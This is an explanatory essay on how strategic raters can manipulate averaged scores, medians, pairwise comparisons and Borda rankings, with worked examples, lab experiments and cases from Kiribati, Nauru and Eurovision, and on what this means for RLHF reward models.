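# How easily strategic raters can manipulate numeric ratings, pairwise comparisons and rankings

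## Three ways to ask for a judgement, and what it means to manipulate one

Many collective decisions combine the judgements of people who disagree. These people are raters, whether they are citizens electing a mayor, judges placing figure skaters, or paid annotators telling an AI company which chatbot answers they like. Whoever designs the process has to choose what to ask raters for, usually a score for each item, a choice between two items, or an ordering of several.

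A rater who cares about the combined result may answer untruthfully to move it toward what he or she prefers, and such a rater is called strategic. This is an old problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences become collective decisions. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, recounts that the French Academy of Sciences experimented with a points system proposed by its member Jean-Charles de Borda but did not pursue it because voters could manipulate it. Borda replied that his scheme was "intended for only honest men".

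### One prompt, three responses, five raters

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a fixed-rate or a variable-rate mortgage, and five raters read three possible responses. Response A explains the trade-off and asks two questions about the user's finances. Response B recommends the fixed rate outright. Response C tells the user to see an adviser.

For a numeric rating, each rater scores each response on a fixed scale, here from 1 to 7. For a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two of the responses and picks the better one. For a ranking, the rater orders all three responses from best to worst. Ratings are cardinal feedback, meaning they record how much better one response is than another. Comparisons and rankings are ordinal and record only which is better.

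| Rater | A | B | C | Ranking | A or B? | A or C? | B or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 | A, B, C | A | A | B |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | A, B, C | A | A | B |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | A, C, B | A | A | C |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | B, A, C | B | A | B |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | B, A, C | B | A | B |

Every entry in the table is honest. No rater gives two responses the same number, so the ratings determine the ranking, and the ranking determines the comparisons. Rater 3, for instance, prefers no advice to blunt advice and so picks C over B. The ratings cannot be recovered from the rankings or comparisons. Raters 1 and 2 submit identical rankings, although rater 1 rates A and C five points apart and rater 2 rates them three points apart.

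Raters 4 and 5 each prefer B by one point, and no outside standard determines whether such a mild preference should be reported as 6 against 5 or 7 against 5. This makes dishonesty harder to identify in ratings than in the other two formats. A rater who ranks A below C when he prefers A has clearly stated something false, whereas one who stretches a gap from one point to four has kept the order right but exaggerated the strength of his preference.

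### From answers to scores

An aggregation rule turns the raters' reports into one result. For ratings, the simplest rule is the mean, which gives A 5.8, B 5.0 and C 2.8. The medians are 6, 5 and 3. A developer who needs scores for responses that no rater has seen can instead train a regression model to predict the rating from a response's text.

Comparisons contain no numbers to average, so the scores have to come from a statistical model. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden score $r$, and the chance that A beats B is

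$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means A wins 95% of the time. Only the gap matters, because adding the same constant to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the fitting step as maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is done by minimising the sum of $\log(1+e^{-(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}})})$ over all comparisons.

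The five raters make fifteen comparisons. A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 5 to 0, and B beats C by 4 to 1. The best-fitting scores put A 0.70 above B, and B 1.89 above C. The fitted chance that A beats B is 67%, although only 60% of the raters chose A over B. This is because each response gets a single score, fitted to all three pairings at once, and A's five wins over C widen its lead over B. Raters' answers about C therefore affect the gap between A and B.

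Rankings allow either approach. The Borda count gives a response one point for each response ranked below it and adds the points across raters, so A gets 8, B gets 6 and C gets 1. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of three and then the better of the remaining two. At each step, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to $e^r$. With only two items, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes. Many developers split a ranking into pairs and fit Bradley–Terry to them.

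The choice of format can affect accuracy even when nobody lies. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons to a set of responses that already had ratings, so that researchers could test regression and Bradley–Terry models on matched data. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that regression performed much better on those shared samples. Earlier work on models of about 70 billion parameters had found that the two performed roughly equally. Neither result shows which format is easier to manipulate.

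### What happens to the scores afterwards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses scores of this kind to train a chatbot. The developer samples responses from a language model and asks raters to judge them, usually in pairs. The developer then uses these judgements to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that its responses receive high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that raters see only a sparse sample of possible responses, so the reward model has to generalise to other responses, other prompts and other people. A misreport about a mortgage answer could therefore, in principle, change what the chatbot tells someone about pensions.

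Three design choices are easy to confuse here: the format (what the rater fills in), the aggregation rule, and the use (what somebody does with the combined result).

Rankings can be counted under very different rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters who rank three alternatives. Under the Borda count, one alternative wins with 25 points against 24 and 20. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, eliminates the Borda winner first, because it has only 6, and elects another. A third method, ranked pairs, elects the remaining alternative. A question about how easily voters can manipulate rankings therefore has to specify the rule.

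The rule may also discard part of what the format collects. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes interfaces on which raters mark how strongly they prefer one response. One example is the eight-point scale, with no option for a tie, that Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude. He reports that almost every developer then reduces the answer to a chosen and a rejected response before training. Where that happens, a rater who marks the extreme end of the scale has no more influence than one who marks the mildest preference.

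How the scores are used matters just as much. If a developer publishes only the top-scoring response, which is A in the running example, a rater who favours B gains nothing from raising B's score unless B overtakes A. In the idealised case of RLHF that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the trained chatbot instead gives each response with probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If the three responses start out equally likely and the fitted scores above serve as rewards, the chatbot gives A about 64% of the time and B about 32% when $\beta$ is 1, and 89% and 11% when $\beta$ is 3. Even a small increase in B's score makes the chatbot give B slightly more often, so a rater who favours B has a reason to raise its score even when B cannot overtake A.

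That does not make sampling worse for honesty in general. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that under certain conditions pooled RLHF has the same expected effect on people's welfare as a lottery that draws a rater at random for each question and follows that rater's choice. If raters choose without noise, a rater who prefers B but votes for A only lowers B's chance, so lying never helps. The proof assumes that preferences are linear in a fixed set of features and that the chatbot meets the same mix of questions in use as in training. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also start from pairwise comparisons and a Bradley–Terry model, but they examine methods that search for the single policy (way of responding) with the highest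 estimated welfare. Under those methods, lying can help. The two analyses also differ in other ways, such as how noisy the raters' choices are, so the difference in results can't be attributed solely to how the comparisons are used. Still, together they show that the pairwise format alone does not determine whether honesty is a rater's best strategy.

### Strategic, careless and hostile

A careless rater also submits false reports, because he misreads a response, gets tired or clicks at random. These random errors have no consistent direction, so over many raters they largely cancel in a mean, and in a Bradley–Terry fit they mostly push the scores closer together. Lambert warns that honest raters also have systematic biases, which do not cancel. Unlike careless or biased raters, a strategic rater chooses his false reports to get a result he wants, and he will change them if the aggregation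 rule changes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast their problem with work on corrupted data, in which an attacker alters some fraction of the whole dataset, flipping other people's answers or even changing the items they judged. Raters 4 and 5 can each fill in only one row of the table and cannot change the others. Someone who opens twenty accounts is harder to classify, since he fills in twenty rows but edits nobody else's answers.

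The distinction matters because removing the reason to lie may be enough to deal with a strategic rater, while a designer facing an attacker wants a rule that limits the damage from bad data, whatever the motive behind it.

### Strategyproofness and four ways to measure its absence

A rule that removes the reason entirely is strategyproof. Write $x_i$ for rater $i$'s honest report, $x_i'$ for any other report that he could submit, $x_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports, $f$ for the rule and $u_i$ for how much rater $i$ values a result. The rule is strategyproof if

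$$u_i\big(f(x_i, x_{-i})\big) \ \ge\ u_i\big(f(x_i', x_{-i})\big)$$

for every rater, every honest report, every misreport and every combination of the others' reports. Honesty is then at least as good as anything else the rater could do, even if he knows exactly what the others have said and even if they are lying. The definition depends on what the rater wants. A rater who wants B to come first and a rater who wants B's final score to land near his own rating have different $u_i$, and a rule may be strategyproof for one and not for the other.

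Majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. With three or more options, impossibility theorems show that no ranking-based rule most people would accept is strategyproof. Since rules usually fail this test, comparing formats requires finer measures, four of which are useful.

The crudest test for manipulability is whether any profitable misreport exists. A rule is strategyproof if none does, so a single contrived set of ballots is enough to fail it. The test doesn't distinguish a rule that voters could exploit in every election from one that they could exploit in one election in a million.

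A more informative measure is how far one report moves the result. For ratings, the natural unit is points of the final score. For a chatbot that samples its answers, it is the share of answers that each response gets. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a version of this measure, calling a method ε-strategyproof if no rater can gain more than ε in expected utility by misreporting. For rankings, one proposal is to count how many places a voter can move the winner up his own true ranking by lying. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, object that one place may matter a great deal to one voter and hardly at all to another with the same ranking. They propose counting how many extra copies of his truthful ballot would help a voter as much as his best lie.

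Another measure of manipulability is the number of reports it takes to change the winner. Pritchard and Wilson's *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* studies this for points systems such as Borda's, assuming that every voter is equally likely to hold any ordering. The gaps between candidates' total scores then grow only with the square root of the number of voters, and so does the typical size of the coalition needed. An electorate a hundred times larger therefore needs a coalition only about ten times larger. However, the assumption makes elections unusually close, and Berker and colleagues call it far from realistic in many cases. Pritchard and Wilson also say that no rule is least manipulable in an absolute sense, because the comparison depends on how voters behave and on the measure used.

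Finally, manipulation depends on how much the rater knows. The definition of strategyproofness assumes that he knows everyone else's reports, which Grossi considers reasonable for a small committee or an election with good polls and otherwise a worst case. Under a weaker test, he knows only some of the facts, and a rule counts as manipulable only if some lie never hurts him and sometimes helps, whatever the other facts are. By that test the Borda count, which is easy to manipulate with full information, is safe against a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) cautions that this standard is fairly easy to meet. A rater must also know the rule itself, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand it. Raters 4 and 5 might understand the rule perfectly and still not know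 that B has to beat A rather than C.

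## Numeric ratings: exaggeration under an average and under a median

Suppose rater 5 does know that the contest is between A and B, and that the developer will publish whichever response has the higher mean. The honest means are 5.8 for A and 5.0 for B, and rater 5's honest scores are 5 for A and 6 for B. If he reports 1 and 7 instead, A's mean falls to 5.0 and B's rises to 5.2, so B wins. One rater out of five has changed the winner by exaggerating a one-point preference into a six-point one.

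### How far one rater can move a mean

Changing one score by $d$ points changes the mean of $n$ scores by $d/n$. One rater can therefore move a mean by at most the width of the scale divided by $n$. On a scale from 1 to 7, that is 6/5, or 1.2 points, with five raters and 0.06 points with 100. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, give the same formula for votes on how to split a budget, and note that it holds whatever the other votes are.

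A rater can shift an average by the full 1.2 points only by moving a score from one end of the scale to the other, and an honest score is usually already partway there. Rater 5 can lower his score for A by four points but raise his score for B by only one, so most of his influence comes from marking A down. Someone who honestly scores A 1 and B 7 has no room to exaggerate. Raters with mild preferences, like raters 4 and 5, have the most to gain.

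Raters 1, 2 and 3 can exaggerate too. If they all report 7 for A and 1 for B, while raters 4 and 5 report the reverse, the means are 4.6 for A and 3.4 for B. A wins again, but the ratings now contain no more information than a 3 to 2 majority vote. They no longer show how strongly each rater prefers A or B, which was the reason for asking for scores. Exaggeration by everyone does not harm the majority's favourite here, but the winner changes when some raters exaggerate and others stay honest.

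### Why the ends of the scale are the best reply

A rater who only wants B to beat A gives A the lowest possible rating and B the highest, because every point he takes from A or adds to B helps B and has no downside for him.

Extreme scores are also usually best for a rater with a more modest aim, who wants an item's final score to match his own opinion of it. Let $p_i$ be the mean that rater $i$ would like to see and $x_j$ the score that rater $j$ reports. To bring the mean to exactly $p_i$, he has to report

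$$x_i^* = n\,p_i - \sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

or the nearest end of the scale if this number falls outside it. Rater 5 thinks A deserves a 5. The other four scores for A add up to 24, so he should report 25 − 24 = 1, the same score he would give if he were trying to sink A. Rater 3 thinks B deserves a 3, and the other scores for B add up to 22. His ideal report is −7, so he reports 1 and gets B's mean down from 5.0 to 4.6.

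Rearranging the formula shows that the best report differs from the honest one by $n-1$ times the gap between $p_i$ and the mean of the other scores, so the same gap calls for more exaggeration in a larger group. Among 100 raters, someone who thinks an item deserves a 5 should report 1 if the mean of the other scores is 5.05 or higher.

If everybody reasons this way, almost everybody reports an extreme. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) gives the example of five people choosing a number between 0 and 1, whose ideal results are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. If they report honestly, the mean is 0.39. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing his report, the three lowest report 0 and the two highest report 1, so the mean is 0.40. At most one person reports something in between, because that report gives him exactly the result he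 wants. With ideals of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 1, for instance, the fourth person reports 0.8 and brings the mean to 0.36.

### Large elections and approval voting

With three or more items, a strategic rater must also decide how to rate the ones in the middle. Suppose a voter in a large election prefers A to B and B to C. His ballot matters only if two candidates are nearly tied. Each extra point he gives B slightly raises both the chance that B overtakes C, which helps him, and the chance that B overtakes A, which hurts him. Because the electorate is large, each point changes these chances by about the same amount as the one before. So if the first extra point is worth giving, the rest are too, and he should give B the maximum. Otherwise he should give B the minimum.

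Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, prove a general result of this kind for rules that add up points. They call a ballot extremal if it doesn't amount to an abstention and isn't a mixture of other available ballots. If two rules have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, they are strategically equivalent in large elections. On a scale from 1 to 7 with three candidates, the six extremal ballots use only 1s and 7s, with at least one of each. Approval voting, in which voters tick as many candidates as they like and the one with the most ticks wins, has the same six. So if voters are strategic, a large election by scores becomes an approval election, and the five middle points on the scale have no effect.

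The equivalence does not hold for small electorates. Suppose the voter above is one of five raters and knows that the others' totals are either A 10, B 12, C 15 or A 5, B 13, C 15. He gives A, his favourite, a 7 and C a 1. If he gives B a 4, A wins by a point in the first case and B wins by a point in the second. With a 5, B would tie with A in the first case, and with a 3, B would tie with C in the second. The moderate score of 4 is therefore strictly his best choice. The working paper *Overstating* also finds that strategic voters overstate in large elections with several candidates but need not when there are few voters.

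A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is the shortest numeric scale. Raters can't exaggerate on it, because both answers are already extreme, but they can choose where to draw the line between them. Suppose all five raters honestly give a thumbs-up to any response they would score 5 or higher. A then gets five thumbs-up and B gets four. If raters 4 and 5 each give A a thumbs-down instead, B wins by 4 to 3. Neither has reversed his true order of A and B, and it would be hard to show that a response worth 5 out of 7 deserves a thumbs-up. Changing this result took two raters, whereas one was enough with the mean of seven-point scores.

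### The middlemost score

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton proposed using the median instead. He complained that an average gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness". According to *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, one of the cases he had in mind was a jury that must agree on damages after each juror names a sum.

Galton (1907) argued that the median is the only estimate that a majority of voters would not consider too low or too high. In his data, from a competition to guess the weight of an ox, the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the correct weight was 1,198. The competitors were trying to guess correctly, so the result is evidence of the median's accuracy but not of its resistance to strategic raters.

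The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof when the number of raters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. A rater with single-peaked preferences has a favourite final score and likes the result less the further it moves from that score in either direction.

With an odd number of raters, a rater whose favourite score is above the median cannot raise the median towards it. Any report above the median leaves the median unchanged, and any report below it can only lower the median. The same argument works in reverse for a rater whose favourite score is below the median, and a rater whose favourite score is the median already has what he wants. With an even number of raters, the usual rule of averaging the two middle scores allows some manipulation, but always taking the lower of the two does not.

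In the running example, the honest medians are 6 for A and 5 for B. If raters 4 and 5 both rate A 1 and B 7, neither median moves, because their honest ratings were already below A's median and above B's. Under the mean, the same two reports would put B ahead by 5.4 to 4.2.

Moulin also described a family of strategyproof rules in which the designer adds $n-1$ fixed imaginary votes to the $n$ real ones and takes the median of them all. If half of the imaginary votes sit at each end of the scale, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median. Louis and colleagues point out that when five strategic people vote under a mean, the equilibrium result is the one Moulin's rule would give with honest votes and imaginary ones at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In their example with ideals from 0.05 to 0.85, the median of the nine numbers is 0.4, which matches the equilibrium result under the mean. A mean of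 exaggerated reports is therefore less chaotic than it looks, provided that everyone exaggerates skilfully, but nobody can read the raters' opinions off the individual reports.

### Manipulating a grade and manipulating an order

Moulin's theorem covers raters who care about how high an item's score is. Many raters care instead about which item comes first, and the median does not guarantee that honest rating is their best strategy.

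Suppose three raters score A and B as (6, 4), (3, 4) and (5, 6). The medians are 5 for A and 4 for B, so A wins. The third rater prefers B. If he reports (1, 7) instead, A's scores become 6, 3 and 1, so its median falls to 3. B's median is still 4, so B wins. The exaggeration works if he wants B to win, but it would be a mistake if he only wanted A's final score to match his opinion, because A's median was already the 5 he thinks it deserves.

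Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki draw this distinction between manipulating a grade and manipulating an order. They devised majority judgement, a voting method in which voters give each candidate a grade in words, such as "good" or "poor", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. (When two candidates have the same median, the method removes one median grade from each and compares their medians again, until they differ.) Majority judgement is strategyproof for voters who want each final grade to be close to their own, but not for voters who want a particular candidate to win.

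The median still limits what such voters can do. Suppose A has the higher median and a rater prefers B. He can lower A's median only if his honest score for A is at or above it, and he can raise B's median only if his honest score for B is at or below it. If both were true, he would have scored A above B, which contradicts his preferring B. So he can do at most one of the two. The third rater above can only pull A down, and raters 4 and 5 in the running example can do neither. Under a mean, any rater whose scores are not already at the ends of the scale can do both.

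However, a rater who can move a median may move it a long way, as far as the neighbouring scores allow. In the three-rater example, A's median went from 5 to 3. Puppe and Rollmann show that a ninth voter can't move the median at all if the other eight vote for the same amount, but can put it anywhere from nothing to the whole budget if four vote for each extreme. The mean's limit of one $n$th of the scale doesn't apply to a median, and one rater has the most power over a median when the group is polarised.

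Moulin's condition can also fail for a single item. Suppose a rater wants a response to score 7 but would rather it scored 1 than 4, perhaps because the developer rewrites the very worst responses and ignores mediocre ones. If he is one of five raters and learns that three of the others reported 1, 1 and 4, the median can no longer exceed 4, and he can guarantee a median of 1 by reporting 1. Yoshimura (2026) proves in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* that, with an odd number $n$ of voters, a rater must know at least $(n+1)/2$ of the other reports to find a misreport that can help and can never hurt. That is more than half of them, and in this case three out of four. No other rule in a broad class of rules that treat voters equally requires a rater to know more.

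### What people do in experiments

Theories differ on how much people will misreport when their votes are averaged. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, tested this in an experiment on choosing the quantity of a public good. The payoffs gave each participant a preferred quantity. The results fell between honest and fully strategic voting.

Louis and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 135 students in Cyprus. In each of about 80 rounds, groups of five voted on a number from 1 to 100, and each student earned 100 points minus the distance between the group's number and their own ideal. Students could see each other's ideals and watch the votes change on screen until time ran out. For a third of the students, the group's number was the mean of the votes. For another third it was the median, and for the rest it was a trimmed mean, which drops the highest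 and lowest votes.

| Average distance | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes from the voter's own ideal | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| The middle voter's vote from his or her ideal | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| The two outermost voters' votes from their ideals | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |
| Group result from the mean of the five ideals | 8.5 | 8.2 | 11.2 |

Under the mean, most votes were at an end of the scale, and trimming hardly changed that. The median made votes more honest on average, but the outermost voters misreported about as much as they did under the mean. Their exact votes almost never affected the result, so they had no reason to lie or to be careful.

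In the last row of the table, the mean of largely dishonest votes came closer to the group's average opinion than the median of more honest ones, so honest reports don't guarantee a better estimate of that average. The size of the difference depends on the groups, since the experimenters deliberately chose sets of ideals for which the rules should give different results. But the conclusion holds more generally, because a median discards information about how far the other opinions are from the middle, whether or not they are honest.

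In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had 120 participants, in groups of five, vote on how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Each project received either the mean of the group's votes or, under a second rule, the median, scaled so that the three amounts added up to 100. Only 6% of votes were honest under the mean, compared with 19% under the median.

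Four out of five votes under the median were dishonest, although the rule gives raters little reason to lie. It evidently gave most participants little reason to be honest either, because they could report many different things without affecting the result. For the same reason, about 60% of the votes were best replies to honest voting by the others. When participants knew each other's preferences, those whose vote could decide the outcome were honest 42% of the time, and the rest 19%. Some participants wrote in a questionnaire that they had tried to irritate the others.

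The scaling step also let participants gain by misreporting. In one set-up, a participant wanted the money split 20, 20 and 60. If everyone had been honest, the result would have been 12.5, 12.5 and 75, but she could have got exactly the split she wanted by reporting 35, 35 and 30. None of the participants in that position, or in a similar one in another set-up, found such a misreport. Under the mean, they only had to work out which extreme to report, and many did.

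These experiments all took place in laboratories, with money at stake. For their 2022 study, Puppe and Rollmann left the laboratory and invited 510 students in Karlsruhe to vote by email on real donations. Each group of 17 had €100 to divide between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden, and 140 students voted. Under the mean, nearly everyone should in theory vote to give all the money to one project. But the votes under the mean and the median were statistically indistinguishable. Only 5 of 74 voters under the mean and 6 of 66 under the median said they had misreported their preference.

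The researchers could not observe what the students truly wanted, and people may not admit to misreporting. Still, if voters under the mean had exaggerated anywhere near as much as the laboratory participants did, their votes should have been more spread out. Practice is one likely reason for the difference. When laboratory participants voted under the mean without knowing the others' preferences, 21% of votes were honest in the first round and 2% in the fifth. The Karlsruhe students voted once and earned nothing from the result.

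## Rankings: Borda counts in Pacific elections and Eurovision juries

The Borda count gives a response one point for each response ranked below it. Rater 5 can't turn a one-point preference into a six-point one, because a ranking contains no ratings, but he can still change how many points separate two responses. In the running example, the honest totals are 8 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C. If rater 5 reports B, C, A instead of B, A, C, the totals become 7, 6 and 2. If rater 4 also makes this change, the totals become 6, 6 and 3, and A and B tie.

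Social choice theorists call this tactic burying, which means ranking a strong rival below items the rater likes less. Raters 4 and 5 must both rank A below C, though neither believes A is worse, and each must give C a point. A Borda ballot on three responses works like a rating form on which the rater must use each of the scores 0, 1 and 2 exactly once, so the rater cannot lower A's score without raising another response's score.

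This side effect can decide the result when both camps bury each other's favorite. Suppose eleven raters judge A, B and C. Five rank them A, B, C, four rank them B, A, C, one ranks them C, A, B and one ranks them C, B, A. Honest rankings give A 15 points, B 14 and C 4. If B's four supporters bury A, B wins with 14 points to A's 11 and C's 8. If A's five supporters then bury B, C wins with 13 points to A's 11 and B's 9, although nine of the eleven raters think C is the worst response.

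A rater who knows the others' totals can easily work out his best ballot. Teplova and Ianovski (2022) prove in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* that the following ranking gets him a better result if any false ranking can, under any rule that awards points by position. He first lists the items he prefers to the expected winner, starting with the one that has the most points from the other raters. He then lists the expected winner and everything he likes no better, putting the item with the most points from the others last. For rater 5, who prefers only B to A, this gives B, C, A.

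### More items, more room to manipulate

With three responses, raters 4 and 5 together managed only a tie. Suppose the developer adds two weak responses, D and E, which all five raters honestly put at the bottom. The honest totals for A, B and C rise to 18, 16 and 11. If rater 5 now reports B, C, D, E, A, A's total falls to 15 and B wins with 16. Rater 5 can do this without rater 4 because he has two more responses to put between B and A.

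A Borda count of $m$ items puts adjacent items one point apart and the first and last items $m-1$ points apart. If a rater's honest ranking has B first and A second, he can add $m-2$ points to B's lead by ranking A last. That is one extra point with three items and eight with ten. On a scale from 1 to 7, he can widen a one-point gap by at most five points, however many items there are.

Extra items can change a Borda result even if every rater is honest. Suppose B's supporters submit two slightly worse copies of B, and every rater ranks the copies directly below B. Raters 4 and 5 now have both copies between B and A, so B gains two points on A from each of them. Raters 1, 2 and 3 rank A above B and the copies below both, so the gap on their ballots stays the same. B wins by 16 points to 14. With only one copy, A and B would have tied. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues,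 2026) finds the same weakness in public leaderboards that pool pairwise votes on AI models.

### A pact in Kiribati's parliament

From independence in 1979 until 2002, the Pacific republic of Kiribati used a form of the Borda count to decide who could run for president. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly 2002) describes the procedure. Each member of parliament ranked four of the proposed candidates, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and unranked candidates got none. The four candidates with the most points then stood in a national election, and the one with the most votes won.

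In 1991 the popular first president, Ieremia Tabai, had reached the three-term limit. Four groups in parliament proposed two candidates each. Howard Van Trease, whose analysis Reilly draws on, reports that the government had agreed to swap preferences with the Waaki ae Boou, a group of independents.

| Candidate | Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
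| Roniti Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Beniamina Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

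The pact's candidates took all four places. Tito led the opposition and Tentoa led the other group of independents. Both were among the country's more popular politicians, and many voters were surprised to find neither on the ballot. Boanareke and Tinga went back to their home islands and did not campaign. Together they got less than 10% of the national vote, and Teannaki became president.

Nobody had ranked Boanareke or Tinga first. Each member had to rank four candidates, so without these two dummy candidates, members of the pact would have had to give more points to real rivals. The table suggests that most pact members put their own leader first, the two dummies second and third, and their partners' leader fourth. The 28 members who ranked Teannaki or Teiwaki first had 280 points to give, and the four nominees received 278. Nobody recorded the members' honest rankings, so the number who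 misreported is unknown, but Reilly considers it a clear case of manipulation.

The plan would have failed if three of the members who put Tinga third had put Tito there instead. Tito would then have beaten Tinga by 59 points to 57 and reached the national ballot. The plan would have been impossible if each member had cast one vote and the top four had gone through. Tito had ten supporters, and with only 28 members the pact could not have given more than ten votes to each of four candidates.

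Kiribati's parliament later abandoned the Borda count. The *Election of the Beretitenti (Amendment) Act 2002* gave members a single vote each, in a secret ballot with two rounds. (*Beretitenti* means president.) In a memorandum to parliament, the attorney general gave simplicity as the reason and did not mention manipulation.

### Smaller steps in Nauru

Nauru, another Pacific island state, has elected its parliament with a relative of the Borda count since 1971. Desmond Dowdall, then Nauru's Secretary for Justice, persuaded the cabinet to adopt the rule, which gives a candidate one point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. Voters must rank every candidate.

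These shrinking steps limit the effect of burying. In a ten-candidate Borda count, where first place is worth nine points, a voter who moves a rival from second place to last takes away eight. Under the Dowdall rule, the same move takes away 0.4 of a first place, and it could never take away more than half of one, however many candidates stood. In the running example, the honest Dowdall totals are 4 for A, 3.33 for B and 1.83 for C. If raters 4 and 5 both bury A, A still wins by 3.67 to 3.33. Rater 5 could not make B win on his own even if the developer added a hundred weak responses. With honest rankings, B's supporters would need five copies of B to win, compared with two under Borda.

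The same weights also give a voter whose favourite has no chance a reason to rank his second choice first, which doubles his support for it. Under the Borda count with ten candidates, that switch raises the second choice only from eight points to nine. In this respect the Dowdall rule is closer to plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins.

It is unclear how often voters in Nauru misreport their preferences. Reilly found no evidence of damaging strategic voting there, but also little evidence against it. He argues that strategic voters in a mass election would need a lot of information and coordination, whereas a small committee can agree on a plan. That argument is weaker in Nauru than elsewhere, since most of its electorates have only a few hundred voters. Roland Kun, a member of parliament, has said that factions there run extra candidates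 to lower their main rivals' tallies. Comparing Nauru with Kiribati cannot isolate the effect of the weights, because Kiribati's voters were 41 politicians and Nauru's are the general public.

### Six Eurovision juries

In the Eurovision Song Contest, a jury in each country ranks the songs, and its ten favourites receive 12, 10, 8, 7 and so on down to 1 point. The public's votes count separately. A jury may not vote for its own country, but it can help its country's song by withholding points from strong rivals or by arranging for other juries to vote for the song.

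In May 2022 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which runs Eurovision, threw out the jury votes of Azerbaijan, Georgia, Montenegro, Poland, Romania and San Marino. Juries vote on a dress rehearsal, and according to ESC United's *EBU releases statements on irregular voting patterns and Ukraine's victory* (2022), the EBU's voting partner noticed irregularities when it analysed the results after the rehearsal for the second semi-final.

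The EBU gave details a few days later. ESCXTRA's *EBU reveals Eurovision 2022 irregular voting patterns* (2022) reports that four of the six juries had filled their top five places with the other five countries, and another jury had also voted for the same five. The 15 remaining juries ranked five of the six countries outside the top eight, according to the EBU statement quoted in OnEurope's *EBU says more on rigged voting at 2022 Eurovision*.

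Each of the six juries had 17 songs to choose from. A jury that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 6,188 chance of putting a particular five on top. Juries don't choose at random, and neighbouring countries may share tastes, but shared taste is a poor explanation for four such lists when the other juries disagreed so strongly.

The contest's rules, reprinted with the EBU's statement in Wiwibloggs (2022), let the executive supervisor remove votes that show an irregular pattern and replace them with an automatically calculated result. The EBU based the replacements on countries with similar voting records and used them in both the semi-final and the final. In 2019 the EBU dismissed the Belarusian jury for revealing its semi-final votes, but EBU (2019) admitted that human error then produced an incorrect substitute result for the final.

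The EBU's figures show a pattern that ESCXTRA describes as vote swapping, but they do not prove an agreement. If the juries did trade votes, they were colluding, whereas Rater 5 acts alone, burying A because his own false ranking moves the result in his favour. A jury that ranks an ally's song higher may get little from its own ballot, and gains mainly because the ally's jury ranks its song higher in return. Strategyproofness doesn't rule out such trades, because its definition holds everyone else's reports fixed.

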